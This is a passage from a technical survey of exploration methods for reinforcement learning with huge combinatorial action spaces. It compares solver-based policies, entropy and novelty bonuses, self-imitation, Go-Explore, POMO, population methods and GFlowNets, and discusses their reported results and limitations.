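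LSFLOW can represent any probability distribution over legal actions. Each action is a list of zeros and ones, and the solver picks the legal action with the lowest total cost. It will pick a particular action if every element in that action has a cost of −1 and every other element has a cost of +1, because any different action misses a −1 or includes a +1 and so has a higher total. Every legal action therefore has at least one cost vector that selects it, and sampling those vectors in the right proportions produces any mixture of actions. This argument relies on the binary coding. With a linear cost on an order quantity from 0 to 10, the solver would select 0 or 10, and never 5 unless a constraint required a value in between.

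Training favours cost vectors whose actions have high estimated returns. The critic scores the cost vector directly, so the agent calls the solver once per step in the environment and not during the policy update. In a timing test, an update took under a second, compared with about six minutes when the critic scored actions instead. Since the true value jumps wherever the solver switches from one action to another, Kong and colleagues smooth the critic's targets over cost vectors with nearby directions, and found that moderate smoothing worked best.

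The experiments compared LSFLOW with SRL, with SEQUOIA, which places the critic inside the solver's optimization problem, and with a DQN agent that samples 100 legal actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The four tasks involved repeated decisions about scheduling, routing, assigning resources and choosing people for an intervention.

| Task | LSFLOW | SRL | SEQUOIA | Sampling DQN |
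|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 28.85 | 24.50 | 24.00 | 16.89 |
| Routing | 28.51 | 25.32 | 20.99 | 18.29 |
| Assignment | 35.93 | 28.46 | 32.99 | 22.25 |
| Intervention | 17.21 | 13.36 | 10.84 | 15.16 |
| Average | 27.62 | 22.91 | 22.21 | 18.15 |

LSFLOW's average reward is 20.6% higher than that of SRL, the strongest baseline overall. Compared with the best baseline on each task, which was not always SRL, the gain is between 9% and 18%. LSFLOW also trained in 1.3 hours on average, compared with 3.9 for SRL and 9.1 for SEQUOIA.

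In a second experiment, the agents chose whom to test for sexually transmitted infections in real contact networks. LSFLOW found cases faster than SRL for chlamydia and gonorrhoea and did equally well for HIV. For syphilis, it was ahead only early on.

Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to the random policy, and suggest that a deterministic one explores less and can settle in a local optimum. Their experiments do not isolate that cause, because they removed the sphere, the smoothing and the cost-based critic in turn but did not test a deterministic version of their method.

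### Learning which parts go together

Sometimes the agent has only a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. The record still shows which sub-actions occur together, and Landers and colleagues use this information in a two-stage method called structured policy initialization (SPIN). In the first stage, a network receives a state and a recorded joint action with some sub-actions hidden or replaced at random, and learns to predict the originals without using rewards. In the second, the researchers freeze that network and train only small output heads and a few input vectors to choose rewarding actions. The agent no longer has to learn how sub-actions fit together while it learns which actions earn reward.

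The tests compared SPIN with independent heads, an autoregressive policy and SAINT, which has the same kind of network as SPIN but learns everything at once. They used simulated bodies with between six and 38 joint controls, and each method was trained five times with the same algorithm. SPIN's average score over four bodies and four kinds of data was 594, compared with 572 for SAINT, 558 for independent heads and 555 for the autoregressive policy.

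SPIN's advantage in score depended heavily on the data. On records from a single policy, whether half-trained or expert, the best methods scored within 1% of each other. When the records mixed random, mediocre and expert behaviour, SPIN scored 499 and SAINT 439, and on one body SPIN beat the best baseline by 39%. SPIN's gain in speed was more consistent. Including its first stage, SPIN took 223 minutes to reach 95% of the final score of independent heads, while independent heads took 558 and SAINT 845.

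SPIN's lead over SAINT also grew with the number of settings per control on the simulated dog, which has 38 controls. With three settings, SPIN scored 647 and SAINT 635. With thirty settings, or about $10^{56}$ joint actions, SPIN scored 704 and SAINT 563.

To check what the first stage had learned, Landers and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the dog's recorded actions from the frozen network. It got 90% of the individual controls right, and all 38 right in 4.5% of cases. If errors were independent, all 38 would be right in only $0.9^{38} \approx 1.8\%$ of cases, and they take the difference as evidence of coordination. But the difference could also arise because some states are easier to predict than others. If the classifier were 95% accurate in half of the states and 85% accurate in the rest, with independent errors within each state, it would get all 38 right in about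 7% of cases.

SPIN's heads also sample separately given the state, so it is still an independent-heads policy. It could not alternate between France's two plans for Burgundy without sometimes combining parts of both. Its shared network gives each head better information about the state, which is enough when the policy needs only one good joint action per state.

### What a representation can hide

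The methods that start from a proto-action all search near the actor's current output, and their critic has learned only from actions the agent has tried. Suppose 1,000 actions lie on a line, with values that rise steadily towards action 800, but the best action is number 100, whose neighbours are worthless. The actor moves towards 800, and the actions nearest its output never include 100. If the designer had numbered the actions differently, the best action might have been next to the one now numbered 800.

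Learned embeddings can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Terranova and colleagues tested a nearest-action agent on the problem of choosing as few nodes as possible so that every link in a network touches one of them. The agent scored 0.70 after training on small graphs. After training on medium, large or mixed graphs, it scored between 0.01 and 0.03, while a masked softmax policy scored 0.36 to 0.39. They kept the embeddings fixed while the policy trained, and note that this may limit performance. DGRL can work with an uninformative distance, but Hoppe and colleagues' guarantee of local improvement then no longer applies.

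Solvers avoid the problem of distance, but they need a formal description of the legal actions and must run each time the agent acts. Some designs also restrict which network the agent can use. Kong and colleagues left SEQUOIA out of the infection-testing experiment because it cannot use the graph network that the task requires. Solvers also do not extend to an agent whose joint action is a written answer, because no equations define a sensible paragraph the way a few equations define a legal delivery route.

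## Does it help to reward randomness or novelty?

Rewarding randomness or novelty sometimes helps, but less as the number of joint actions grows. Both methods leave the agent's actions unchanged and add reward, either for acting unpredictably or for reaching unfamiliar situations. Rewarding randomness keeps a policy from committing too early but does not direct its exploration. Rewarding novelty does direct it, usually towards new states, but reaching those states may have little to do with finding better joint actions.

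### The entropy bonus

To reward randomness, the agent adds the policy's entropy to its objective and maximizes

$$J(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

where the *entropy weight* $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent will give up for a more random policy.

For a single decision with a separate score for every joint action, the best policy under this objective makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $e^{R(a)/\beta}$. The right weight $\beta$ therefore depends on the number of joint actions. Suppose one joint action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. With four joint actions and $\beta = 0.1$, the good action gets a probability above 0.999. With $10^{24}$ joint actions and the same $\beta$, it gets about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, because the tiny probabilities of all the others add up to almost one. In that case, $\beta$ has to fall below about 0.018 before the good action gets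 half of the probability.

The bonus can also free a policy from a local optimum. Take the two independent heads that get stuck at two Bs, for a reward of 0.6, when both start with a 0.3 probability of A, although two As would earn 1. With the bonus, and as long as both heads have the same probability $p$ of choosing A, the slope for each is

$$1.6p - 0.6 + \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The last term is positive whenever A is the rarer choice. At $p = 0.3$ it outweighs the rest once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.14. Above about 0.21, no stopping point remains near two Bs, so even a policy that has already settled there climbs to $p \approx 0.99$. Gradually removing the bonus then brings $p$ to 1.

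With 17 heads and the same two payoffs, an entropy weight above about 0.11 still moves the policy away from all Bs. But the entropy term now outweighs the reward almost everywhere, so each head settles at nearly even odds. If the bonus then fades, the exact gradient slowly leads to all As. An agent that learns from samples, however, draws all As only about once in 131,072 tries at those odds, and all Bs about as often, so it is again searching by chance.

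### When entropy smooths the landscape

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) reports the same escape with exact gradient ascent on a 5×5 grid that had a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. About 25% of random starting weights led the agent to the worse reward. With an entropy bonus that decayed during training, none did. Better exploration in the usual sense cannot explain this, because exact gradient ascent takes no samples.

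To see what had changed, they evaluated policies along the straight line between the weights of the two solutions. Without the entropy bonus, a valley of poor policies separated two flat regions. With the bonus and some extra randomness in every action, a smooth path connected them, and in some cases the objective rose all the way along it.

They then trained simulated robots with continuous actions. Each run fixed the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the policy's bell curve at a different value, and evaluation used the policy without randomness. On Hopper and Walker, two walking robots, larger values of $\sigma$ sped up learning and raised final rewards to 2 to 8 times those at $\sigma = 0.1$. The best learning rate was also ten times larger at $\sigma = 1$ than at $\sigma = 0.1$. On HalfCheetah, final rewards were about the same for every value, and $\sigma$ had little effect on the curvature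 of the objective.

The researchers examined the effect of smoothing on one poor Hopper policy. When they evaluated it without randomness, the objective curved downward in 84% of the directions they probed, as it would near a local optimum. At $\sigma = 1$, almost none of the curvature could be distinguished from sampling noise, and the objective rose steadily along a straight line to a good policy. Other pairs of policies had no such path between them, and on HalfCheetah they found none at all.

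These experiments were small, with five seeds per setting and linear policies of a few hundred weights. Probing random directions can also miss the few that matter. Grieco and colleagues' proof that PPO's gradient grows sharper as $\sigma$ shrinks supports the general idea, but neither result predicts which environments will benefit.

### Estimating the entropy of a joint action

For an autoregressive policy, an exact entropy bonus requires a sum over every joint action. *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* compares ways to avoid that sum. The simplest uses the single joint action the agent has just sampled and takes $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as the estimate, which is right on average but very noisy. The *smoothed* estimate instead adds up the exact entropy of each sub-action's distribution, given the sub-actions already sampled:

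$$\tilde H(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big[\pi_i(\cdot \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\big].$$

The estimate is also correct on average. The network has already computed these distributions to choose its actions, so for 17 units with 26 orders each, the extra work is a sum over 442 numbers.

The first test had five hunters catch five rabbits on a 5×5 grid. Each hunter has nine possible moves, so there are 59,049 joint actions. The table shows the number of steps to finish, averaged over five seeds.

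| Policy | No bonus | Single-sample estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent heads | 98.7 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Autoregressive, recurrent network | 10.1 | 19.0 | 5.6 |
| Autoregressive, feed-forward network | 21.5 | 37.3 | 10.6 |

The noisy entropy estimate made both autoregressive policies slower than no bonus. With four hunters, the researchers could compute the exact entropy, but for the recurrent network it was barely better than the smoothed estimate, at 8.9 steps against 9.0.

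In the second test, four players each choose one of ten arms, which pay 1 to 10, and the team earns the sum of the distinct arms chosen. The best four arms together pay 34, and the players can divide them up in 24 ways. One of these 24 assignments also pays an extra 166 in one round out of a hundred, an average of 1.66 per round. With the smoothed bonus, the autoregressive policy chose that assignment in 95.0% of the final rounds, up from 39.8% without a bonus. Independent heads chose it in about 20% of rounds with or without the bonus.

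The likely reason is that an autoregressive policy can mix all 24 assignments, as in Fu and colleagues' game, whereas independent heads have to settle on one. A policy that mixed them evenly would get the rare reward about once in 2,400 rounds, or about 40 times in the 100,000 rounds of training. The 20% for independent heads, with a spread of about 40 points between runs, would result if two of the ten runs happened to settle on the right assignment.

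### Early commitment in sequences

Summing entropies over positions has a weakness when the joint action is a long sequence. Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Improving Exploration in Policy Gradient Search*, using symbolic regression, the task of recovering a formula from data points. A recurrent network writes the formula one symbol at a time, choosing among operators such as +, functions such as sin, variables and constants. It learns only from the best formulas in each batch.

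Once a network puts all its probability on one first symbol, it never samples a formula that starts with another, however random its later choices are. Yet this barely reduces its entropy bonus. For a formula of 20 symbols from a set of ten, the largest possible bonus is $20 \log 10 \approx 46$, and the first symbol contributes only 2.3 of that. In experiments by Landajuela and colleagues, the first symbol's entropy fell towards zero early in training while the entropy of later symbols did not, a pattern they call *early commitment*.

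Their remedy gives each position a smaller weight than the one before it:

$$\sum_{i} w^{\,i-1} H\big[\pi_i(\cdot \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\big], \qquad w < 1.$$

With $w = 0.85$, the first of 20 symbols accounts for up to 16% of the largest possible bonus, up from 5%.

They also found a bias in the lengths of the formulas before any training. Suppose that the network is equally likely to choose an operator with two inputs, a function with one, or a variable or constant. An operator opens one more slot to fill than it closes, a function leaves the number unchanged, and a variable or constant closes one. The number of open slots therefore moves up and down at random, and the average length of a finished formula is infinite. With a length limit in place, the vast majority of formulas came out at the maximum length. (The random walk alone would make a third of them a single symbol, so other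 rules on what the network may write presumably contribute.)

To correct this, they subtract a penalty from the network's scores before the softmax. The penalty makes variables and constants less likely before a target position $\lambda$ and two-input operators less likely after it. At position $i$, it equals $(i-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2$. With their settings of $\lambda = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 5$, the penalty is 2.5 at positions 5 and 15, which multiplies the odds of the discouraged symbols by about 0.08. Unlike a hard limit, this prior on length still lets the network learn that a shorter or longer formula is better.

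The tests used 12 standard problems with 100 runs each, and a run counted as a success only if it recovered the exact formula.

| | Standard bonus | Weighted bonus | Length prior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula recovered | 83.8% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| Steps to solve (limit 2,000) | 592.6 | 545.6 | 516.2 | 429.1 |
| Length of best formula | 19.86 | 19.16 | 16.17 | 14.14 |

Together, the two changes cut the share of failed runs from 16.2% to 11.6%. With 1,200 runs per column, that difference is about three times what chance would typically produce. The length prior alone raised recovery by 0.2 points, which is well within chance, though it did save steps. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted bonus, because the researchers tried 25 combinations of two settings for it but only five entropy weights for the standard bonus, and they do not mention using separate problems for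 tuning.

### Counting visits and predicting outcomes

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, even those it has already tried many times. A novelty bonus instead depends on what the agent has done before. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes bonuses based on counts from those based on a predictive model's errors.

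A count-based bonus is often $c/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. After 100 visits, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first. Exact counts help little when almost every screen or board position is new, so some methods estimate how familiar a state is from its similarity to earlier ones.

With a prediction-error bonus, the agent trains a network to predict something about its experience and receives more reward where the prediction is worse. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested this with DQN on 14 Atari games that had been hard for earlier methods, using a model that predicts what happens next. Agents with the bonus learned significantly faster than agents that explored only through occasional random actions, and often kept improving after those agents had stopped. In one game, the model predicted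 resurfacing poorly, so the bonus drew the agent to resurface until it learned to do so at the right time. In another, the scene changed too drastically for the model to predict well, and almost every state earned the same bonus.

Random network distillation (RND), the bonus that Berseth added to PPO and DQN, rewards the agent for its error in predicting the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as they recur. Inherently random events can keep producing errors in a model that predicts what happens next, but they don't in RND because its target is a fixed function of the state.

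### Keeping old policies as starting points

A novelty bonus fades once the agent has seen a state, and the policy may then forget how to get there. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, keep every earlier policy and call the collection a *policy cover*. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs the policies in the cover and records which combinations of state and action they reach.
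2. It assigns a bonus to the combinations they rarely reach.
3. It trains a new policy on the reward plus the bonus. Each attempt begins with an old policy, which acts for a random number of steps before the new one takes over.
4. It adds the new policy to the cover.

The handover in the third step gives the agent the wide range of starting states that the convergence theorems for exact gradients require, even though the environment always starts it in the same state.

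Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a pair of combination locks. The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains of length $H$. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and the other continues along the chain with a penalty of $1/H$. The chains end in rewards of 5 and 2. An agent that acts at random reaches the end once in $10^H$ tries, and every small improvement makes it fail sooner because that avoids the penalties. The table shows the share of 20 runs that succeeded.

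| Length of lock | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

PPO with RND reached the end of one chain, became nearly deterministic and did not go back to explore the other, so it found the larger reward only about half the time. On MountainCar, where a car gets a small penalty for every push and a reward of 100 for reaching the top of a hill, PPO learned to do nothing. PPO with RND succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while PC-PG found a good policy in all five runs.

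The locks have only ten actions per step. In the tabular case, PC-PG's guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the number of states times the number of actions, so it is useless for $10^{24}$ joint actions. The guarantee is much better if rewards and transitions are linear in a short list of features of each state-action pair. The number of features then replaces that product, and the number of actions enters only through its natural logarithm, about 55.

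In Diplomacy, a 17-unit army in a given position would need 442 features if each possible order had its own. These features could not represent the fact that a support order is useful only alongside the matching move. Adding a feature for every pair of orders would add about 92,000 more. Errors in the features also weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the shortfall then includes the square root of the number of actions, and that square root is $10^{12}$ here.

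### Bonuses with the learner held fixed

The locks and MountainCar are problems built to defeat ordinary exploration. On Atari games, the case for bonuses looked weaker when researchers varied only the bonus. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several recent bonuses with the same learner, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They used Montezuma's Revenge, the game that had drawn the most attention from exploration researchers, the full set of seven games known to be hard to explore, and some easier games.

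The newer bonuses did not significantly improve performance on Montezuma's Revenge or on the hard games. On the easier games, bonuses sometimes lowered scores and could do worse than taking an occasional random action. These results are compatible with the combination-lock results, because PPO explores only through its own policy and has essentially no chance of reaching a reward on a lock of length 15 without help, whereas Rainbow was already a strong learner. But a bonus that succeeds in one game with one learner may not help in a different game or with a different learner.

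### New states and new joint actions

Most of these bonuses reward unfamiliar states, so they don't distinguish between joint actions that lead to the same state. In the task where only one combination of ten sub-actions earns a reward, for example, every wrong combination might lead to the same failed state. That state becomes familiar after a few tries, so the bonus disappears when the agent has tried only a few of the ten billion combinations.

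Diplomacy has the opposite problem. After the opening, a great many joint actions lead to positions the agent has never seen, so they all earn about the same bonus, much as in the Atari game where the predictive model could not keep up. Counting joint actions instead of states does not help, because there are $10^{24}$ of them. Ten billion random tries would almost certainly include no repeats, so every try would earn the full bonus.

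Counting smaller combinations is more useful, but its benefit is limited. Any particular pair of orders from a 17-unit army comes up about once in 676 random tries, so after a million tries the agent has seen each pair about 1,500 times and the bonus for pairs is close to zero. If a good outcome depends on five particular orders, that combination comes up about once in 12 million tries, and the bonus for pairs gives the agent no reason to prefer it. PC-PG partly avoids this problem by rewarding unfamiliar combinations of state and action, but in a large action space its features determine which joint actions count as unfamiliar.

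### How far more samples go

A simple alternative to an exploration bonus is to train on more experience. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the survival game Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times faster. Simple PPO reached 90% of the maximum return in this version after a billion steps, in less than an hour. They also built a harder game, Craftax, which they describe as requiring deep exploration.

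Some plateaus that look like exploration failures have other causes. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that in some regimes PPO stops improving for reasons other than the known problems of exploration, network capacity or optimization. They treat PPO as stochastic optimization, where noisy optimization steps can stall progress and using more samples per step reduces the noise. On Kinetix, a set of simulated 2D physics tasks, PPO with standard settings stopped improving within ten billion environment steps. With over a million parallel environments, it kept improving for up to a trillion.

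A trillion tries would also be enough to find some rare joint actions by luck. A policy that kept choosing at random would find the one rewarded combination of ten sub-actions about 100 times. If only one of $10^{24}$ joint actions were good, the policy would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

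## Does it help to keep, imitate or search around the best solutions found?

Keeping, imitating or searching around the best solutions helps most when the goal is one excellent solution rather than a high average. Suppose one policy always writes a formula that scores 0.6, while another scores 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0.1 on the rest. The second policy averages only 0.19, so a policy gradient moves away from it. But a hundred of its attempts will almost certainly include a formula that scores 1.

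A Diplomacy player cannot take back the orders it submits, so its average result matters. An agent that writes formulas or plans routes can usually score many attempts and keep only the best, but ordinary policy gradients still train it to maximize its average score.

### Training on the top of each batch

The *risk-seeking policy gradient* changes the objective from the average reward of all samples to the average reward of the best fraction $\varepsilon$. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) define it as

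$$J_{\text{risk}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) \mid R(\tau) \ge R_\varepsilon\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a sampled formula and $R_\varepsilon$ is the reward that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples reach. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau)-R_\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid R(\tau) \ge R_\varepsilon\big].$$

The agent samples a batch, discards everything below the threshold, and uses the threshold as the baseline for the rest. Subtracting this baseline accounts for the threshold moving when the policy changes.

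Suppose a batch has 1,000 formulas and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Half of them start with symbol A and score 0.6. The other half start with B, and of these, 50 score 1 and 450 score 0.1. The best 100 are the 50 B formulas that score 1 and 50 A formulas, so the threshold is 0.6. Only those 50 B formulas score above it, so the update makes B more likely. The ordinary gradient makes B less likely, because B's average score is 0.19, below A's 0.6.

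Petersen and colleagues tested this on the same 12 symbolic regression problems that Landajuela and colleagues later used, with 100 runs per problem and two million formulas per run. The risk-seeking gradient recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, against 46.7% for the ordinary policy gradient with the same network and constraints. On one polynomial, the risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 100% of runs and the ordinary gradient in 1%. When the target was $\sqrt{x}$, the ordinary gradient ended with the higher average reward but recovered the formula in 5% of runs, against 96% for the risk-seeking gradient.

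The method still depends on what the policy samples. If every formula in the top tenth scores 0.6, none differs from the threshold and the reward provides no gradient. None of the methods recovered the hardest of the 12 formulas. Landajuela and colleagues found that the policy still committed early to a first symbol with this method, so they changed the entropy bonus.

### A queue of the best programs

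The risk-seeking gradient forgets a good formula as soon as the batch is over. Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, keep the best $K$ distinct programs found so far and train the network to reproduce them:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_k),$$

where $\tilde a_k$ is the $k$-th program in the queue. The network then writes new programs, any that beat the worst in the queue replace it, and the cycle repeats. Reward decides which programs enter the queue but has no effect on the size of the update. They chose $K = 10$, because a network easily memorizes a very short queue and a long one contains too many bad programs.

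The test language has eight commands, and the programs were 100 characters long, which gives about $10^{90}$ possible programs. There were 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers, and each usually had 16 test cases. Programs earned partial credit for outputs close to the right one. Each method had 25 runs per task and could try 20 million programs per run. The table shows the average number of successful runs, first on the training cases and then with held-out cases added.

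| Method | Successes on training cases | Successes on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Priority queue and policy gradient | 12.9 | 5.4 |

More than half of the queue's successes failed on the held-out cases, often because the program worked only for inputs like those in training. Any method that keeps the best-scoring solutions also keeps the ones that exploit gaps in the scoring.

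The queue did worse than the genetic algorithm on a few tasks, including one that the genetic algorithm solved four times and the queue never solved. Abolafia and colleagues suspect that their setting suits the method because random programs can earn some reward. With no partial credit, the queue would fill with equally worthless programs.

In symbolic regression, Petersen and colleagues found that training with a priority queue recovered 75.2% of formulas, more than the ordinary policy gradient but fewer than the risk-seeking one. When they added random noise to the rewards on one problem, the risk-seeking gradient still worked well, but the queue's results depended heavily on luck, probably because a bad formula with one lucky score can stay in the queue indefinitely.

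### Copying past successes

For games with many steps, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, store past episodes and add a second loss to the usual policy gradient:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\max\big(R - V_\theta(s),\,0\big).$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the stored episode, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the return from state $s$. If an old action led to a return of 100 and the estimate is now 20, the action gets a weight of 80. The weight falls to zero once the estimate reaches 100, and actions with returns below the estimate have no effect.

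Self-imitation addresses the gap that Berseth measured between an agent's best episodes and its learned policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, an ordinary agent sometimes picks up a key by chance but fails to learn to do it regularly. An agent with self-imitation learns this quickly and then explores from a state where it holds the key. Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96.1% to 138.7% of human performance and improved the agent's results on 35 games. In Venture, the agent never received a reward, so it had nothing to imitate.

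The justification assumes a deterministic environment, where the agent can repeat any return it has earned once. If the return came from luck, the agent learns to repeat actions that may not earn it again.

Copying early successes can also lock in a mediocre solution. Oh and colleagues report that an agent using self-imitation learned faster at first on James Bond and Star Gunner but then got stuck. On Star Gunner it ended with about 31,000 points, compared with 57,000 for the same agent without self-imitation. Doing fewer imitation updates, or giving them less weight late in training, solved the problem.

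*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer example of the trap. In its maze, two nearby apples are worth 1 each and distant gold is worth 10, with a small penalty for crossing rocks. PPO with self-imitation soon filled its memory with trips to the apples and stayed at a reward of 2, while the best possible was about 8.5. PPO with a bonus for rarely visited states averaged 4. It sometimes reached the gold but did not learn to repeat the trip.

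*Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) describes the same weakness in a maze with a small reward in one direction and a large one in the other, and proposes training several self-imitating agents pushed towards different parts of the maze. Newer work also pairs imitation with exploration. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that self-imitation makes the entropy of language-model agents collapse. To counter this, it adds an intrinsic reward, one that does not come from the task, and schedules the balance between that reward and self-imitation. *Match or Replay* (2026) adds self-imitation to PPO and concludes that imitation and exploration complement each other. Replaying rare correct answers applies the same idea to language models.

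### Returning before exploring

An agent that explores by adding randomness to every step rarely gets back to the far edge of what it has seen. *Go-Explore* (2019) separates the two jobs. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe the loop:

1. Choose a state from an archive of states reached so far, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring, in the simplest version by restoring a saved copy of the simulator.
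3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, along with the actions that led to it. If the state is already there, keep whichever route is better.

Similar states share one entry. For Atari games, the program shrinks each screen image until frames that look alike become identical.

On Agarwal and colleagues' combination lock of length 15, an agent that always returned to the farthest state it had reached would need about ten tries per step, or 150 in total, instead of the $10^{15}$ that random play needs.

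The archive produces sequences of actions that fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A second stage therefore trains a policy to imitate the best sequences in a randomized version of the game. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier result was 11,618, and 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, while policies trained from the archive succeeded in 99% of trials.

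The second stage took so much computation that Ecoffet and colleagues ran it on only 11 games. The first stage in these experiments needs a simulator that can restore any state. Guo and colleagues avoid that requirement by training a policy to follow stored routes. They store routes to many different places, including routes with low rewards, and favour those leading to places the agent has rarely visited. The agent follows a route to its end and explores from there. It found the gold in the apple maze and averaged 22,616 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 12,338 for PPO with a count-based bonus and the same number of frames. Both agents could read the character's exact position from the game's memory.

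*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes several descendants of Go-Explore with a single algorithm. They keep the archive, but some use a language model to choose which state to return to, and a language-model agent explores from there instead of acting at random.

An archive helps only if the agent can measure progress in intermediate states. If a reward requires ten correct sub-actions and the agent can't tell whether a half-finished joint action is right so far, the archive fills with partial combinations that all look equally promising. The agent then has up to ten billion of them to complete.

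### Many starting points for one problem

An agent can make its attempts differ from the start instead of remembering good solutions. A round trip through five cities is the same trip whichever city comes first, but a network that writes the trip as a list has to pick a first city. It tends to settle on one particular city, and that choice influences all the later ones.

Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, force the network to start once from each of $N$ cities and use the average reward of the $N$ trips as the baseline:

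$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(R(\tau^i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(\tau^j)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^i).$$

The forced first city contributes no gradient, so the network cannot develop a preference for it.

*POMO: Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima for Reinforcement Learning* argues that its shared baseline makes training more resistant to local optima. An earlier method compared each sampled trip with the trip that a copy of the network would make by always taking its most likely choice. Because the two networks are closely related, this comparison can miss weaknesses they share. POMO instead compares each trip with $N-1$ others that have different starting points.

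On random problems with 100 cities, POMO came within 0.14% of the optimal length by taking the best of 800 trips per problem, one from each of the 100 starting cities on each of eight rotated or mirrored copies of the map. Training to full convergence took about a week on one graphics processor, though most of the learning happened on the first day.

POMO's symmetry does not hold for every problem. When vans leave from a depot, a customer in the middle of the best route cannot also be its first stop. POMO is still used, for example to train the network in *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026).

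### Populations that specialize

An agent that gets several attempts at a problem can also divide them among several policies. *Winner Takes It All* (Grinsztajn, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the benefit with three paths. The middle path always gives a reward of 2. The other two average 1.5, and the agent cannot tell which of them is good and which is bad. A single agent with one attempt should therefore take the middle path.

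Suppose there are three paths. The middle one always gives a reward of 2. One side path gives 3 and the other gives 0, and a policy can't tell which is which. If one policy gets two attempts, it does best by taking each path a third of the time, and the better of its two results averages 2.33. If two policies always take opposite side paths, the better of their two results is always 3, although each policy averages 1.5 alone.

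Their method, Poppy, trains $K$ policies on the best result that any of them achieves. The gradient of this objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{second}})\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{best}}(\tau_{\text{best}})\big],$$

so only the winner on each problem learns. If three policies find routes of 100, 103 and 110 km, the first gets an update of weight 3 and the others get none. The weight is the winner's true contribution, because without it the group would have had to use the 103 km route. The main experiments used POMO's baseline instead of the second-best result, though the second-best result worked better in a separate test.

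This rule can also concentrate learning in one or a few policies. When policies start from random weights, the same few often perform best on every problem, so only they improve and their lead grows. Poppy, a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues, therefore trains one policy first, copies it, and then lets the copies specialize. The copies share the large part of the network that processes the problem, which reduces the computation needed. With groups of up to 32 policies, Poppy outperformed earlier reinforcement-learning methods on round trips, delivery routes, packing and job scheduling.

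*Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) builds on POMO and applies the best-of-several objective to a single policy. It finds that the effect depends on how many attempts the agent gets at test time. In *Enabling Population-Based Architectures for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2026) give networks a set of solutions as input. One network improves existing solutions using information from the rest of the set, and another generates new ones that are both good and different. Both ideas helped on two graph problems.

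### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, make variety part of the goal. The agent should produce each solution $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} R(x').$$

Take three solutions with rewards of 1, 3 and 6. The agent builds them in steps. If it goes left, it can then choose the solution worth 1 or the one worth 3. If it goes right, it gets the one worth 6. Now imagine water flowing from the starting point, with each solution receiving as many litres as its reward. In total, 10 litres must leave the start, of which 4 go left and 6 go right. On the left, 1 litre out of 4 goes to the first solution and 3 out of 4 to the second. Using these shares as probabilities gives

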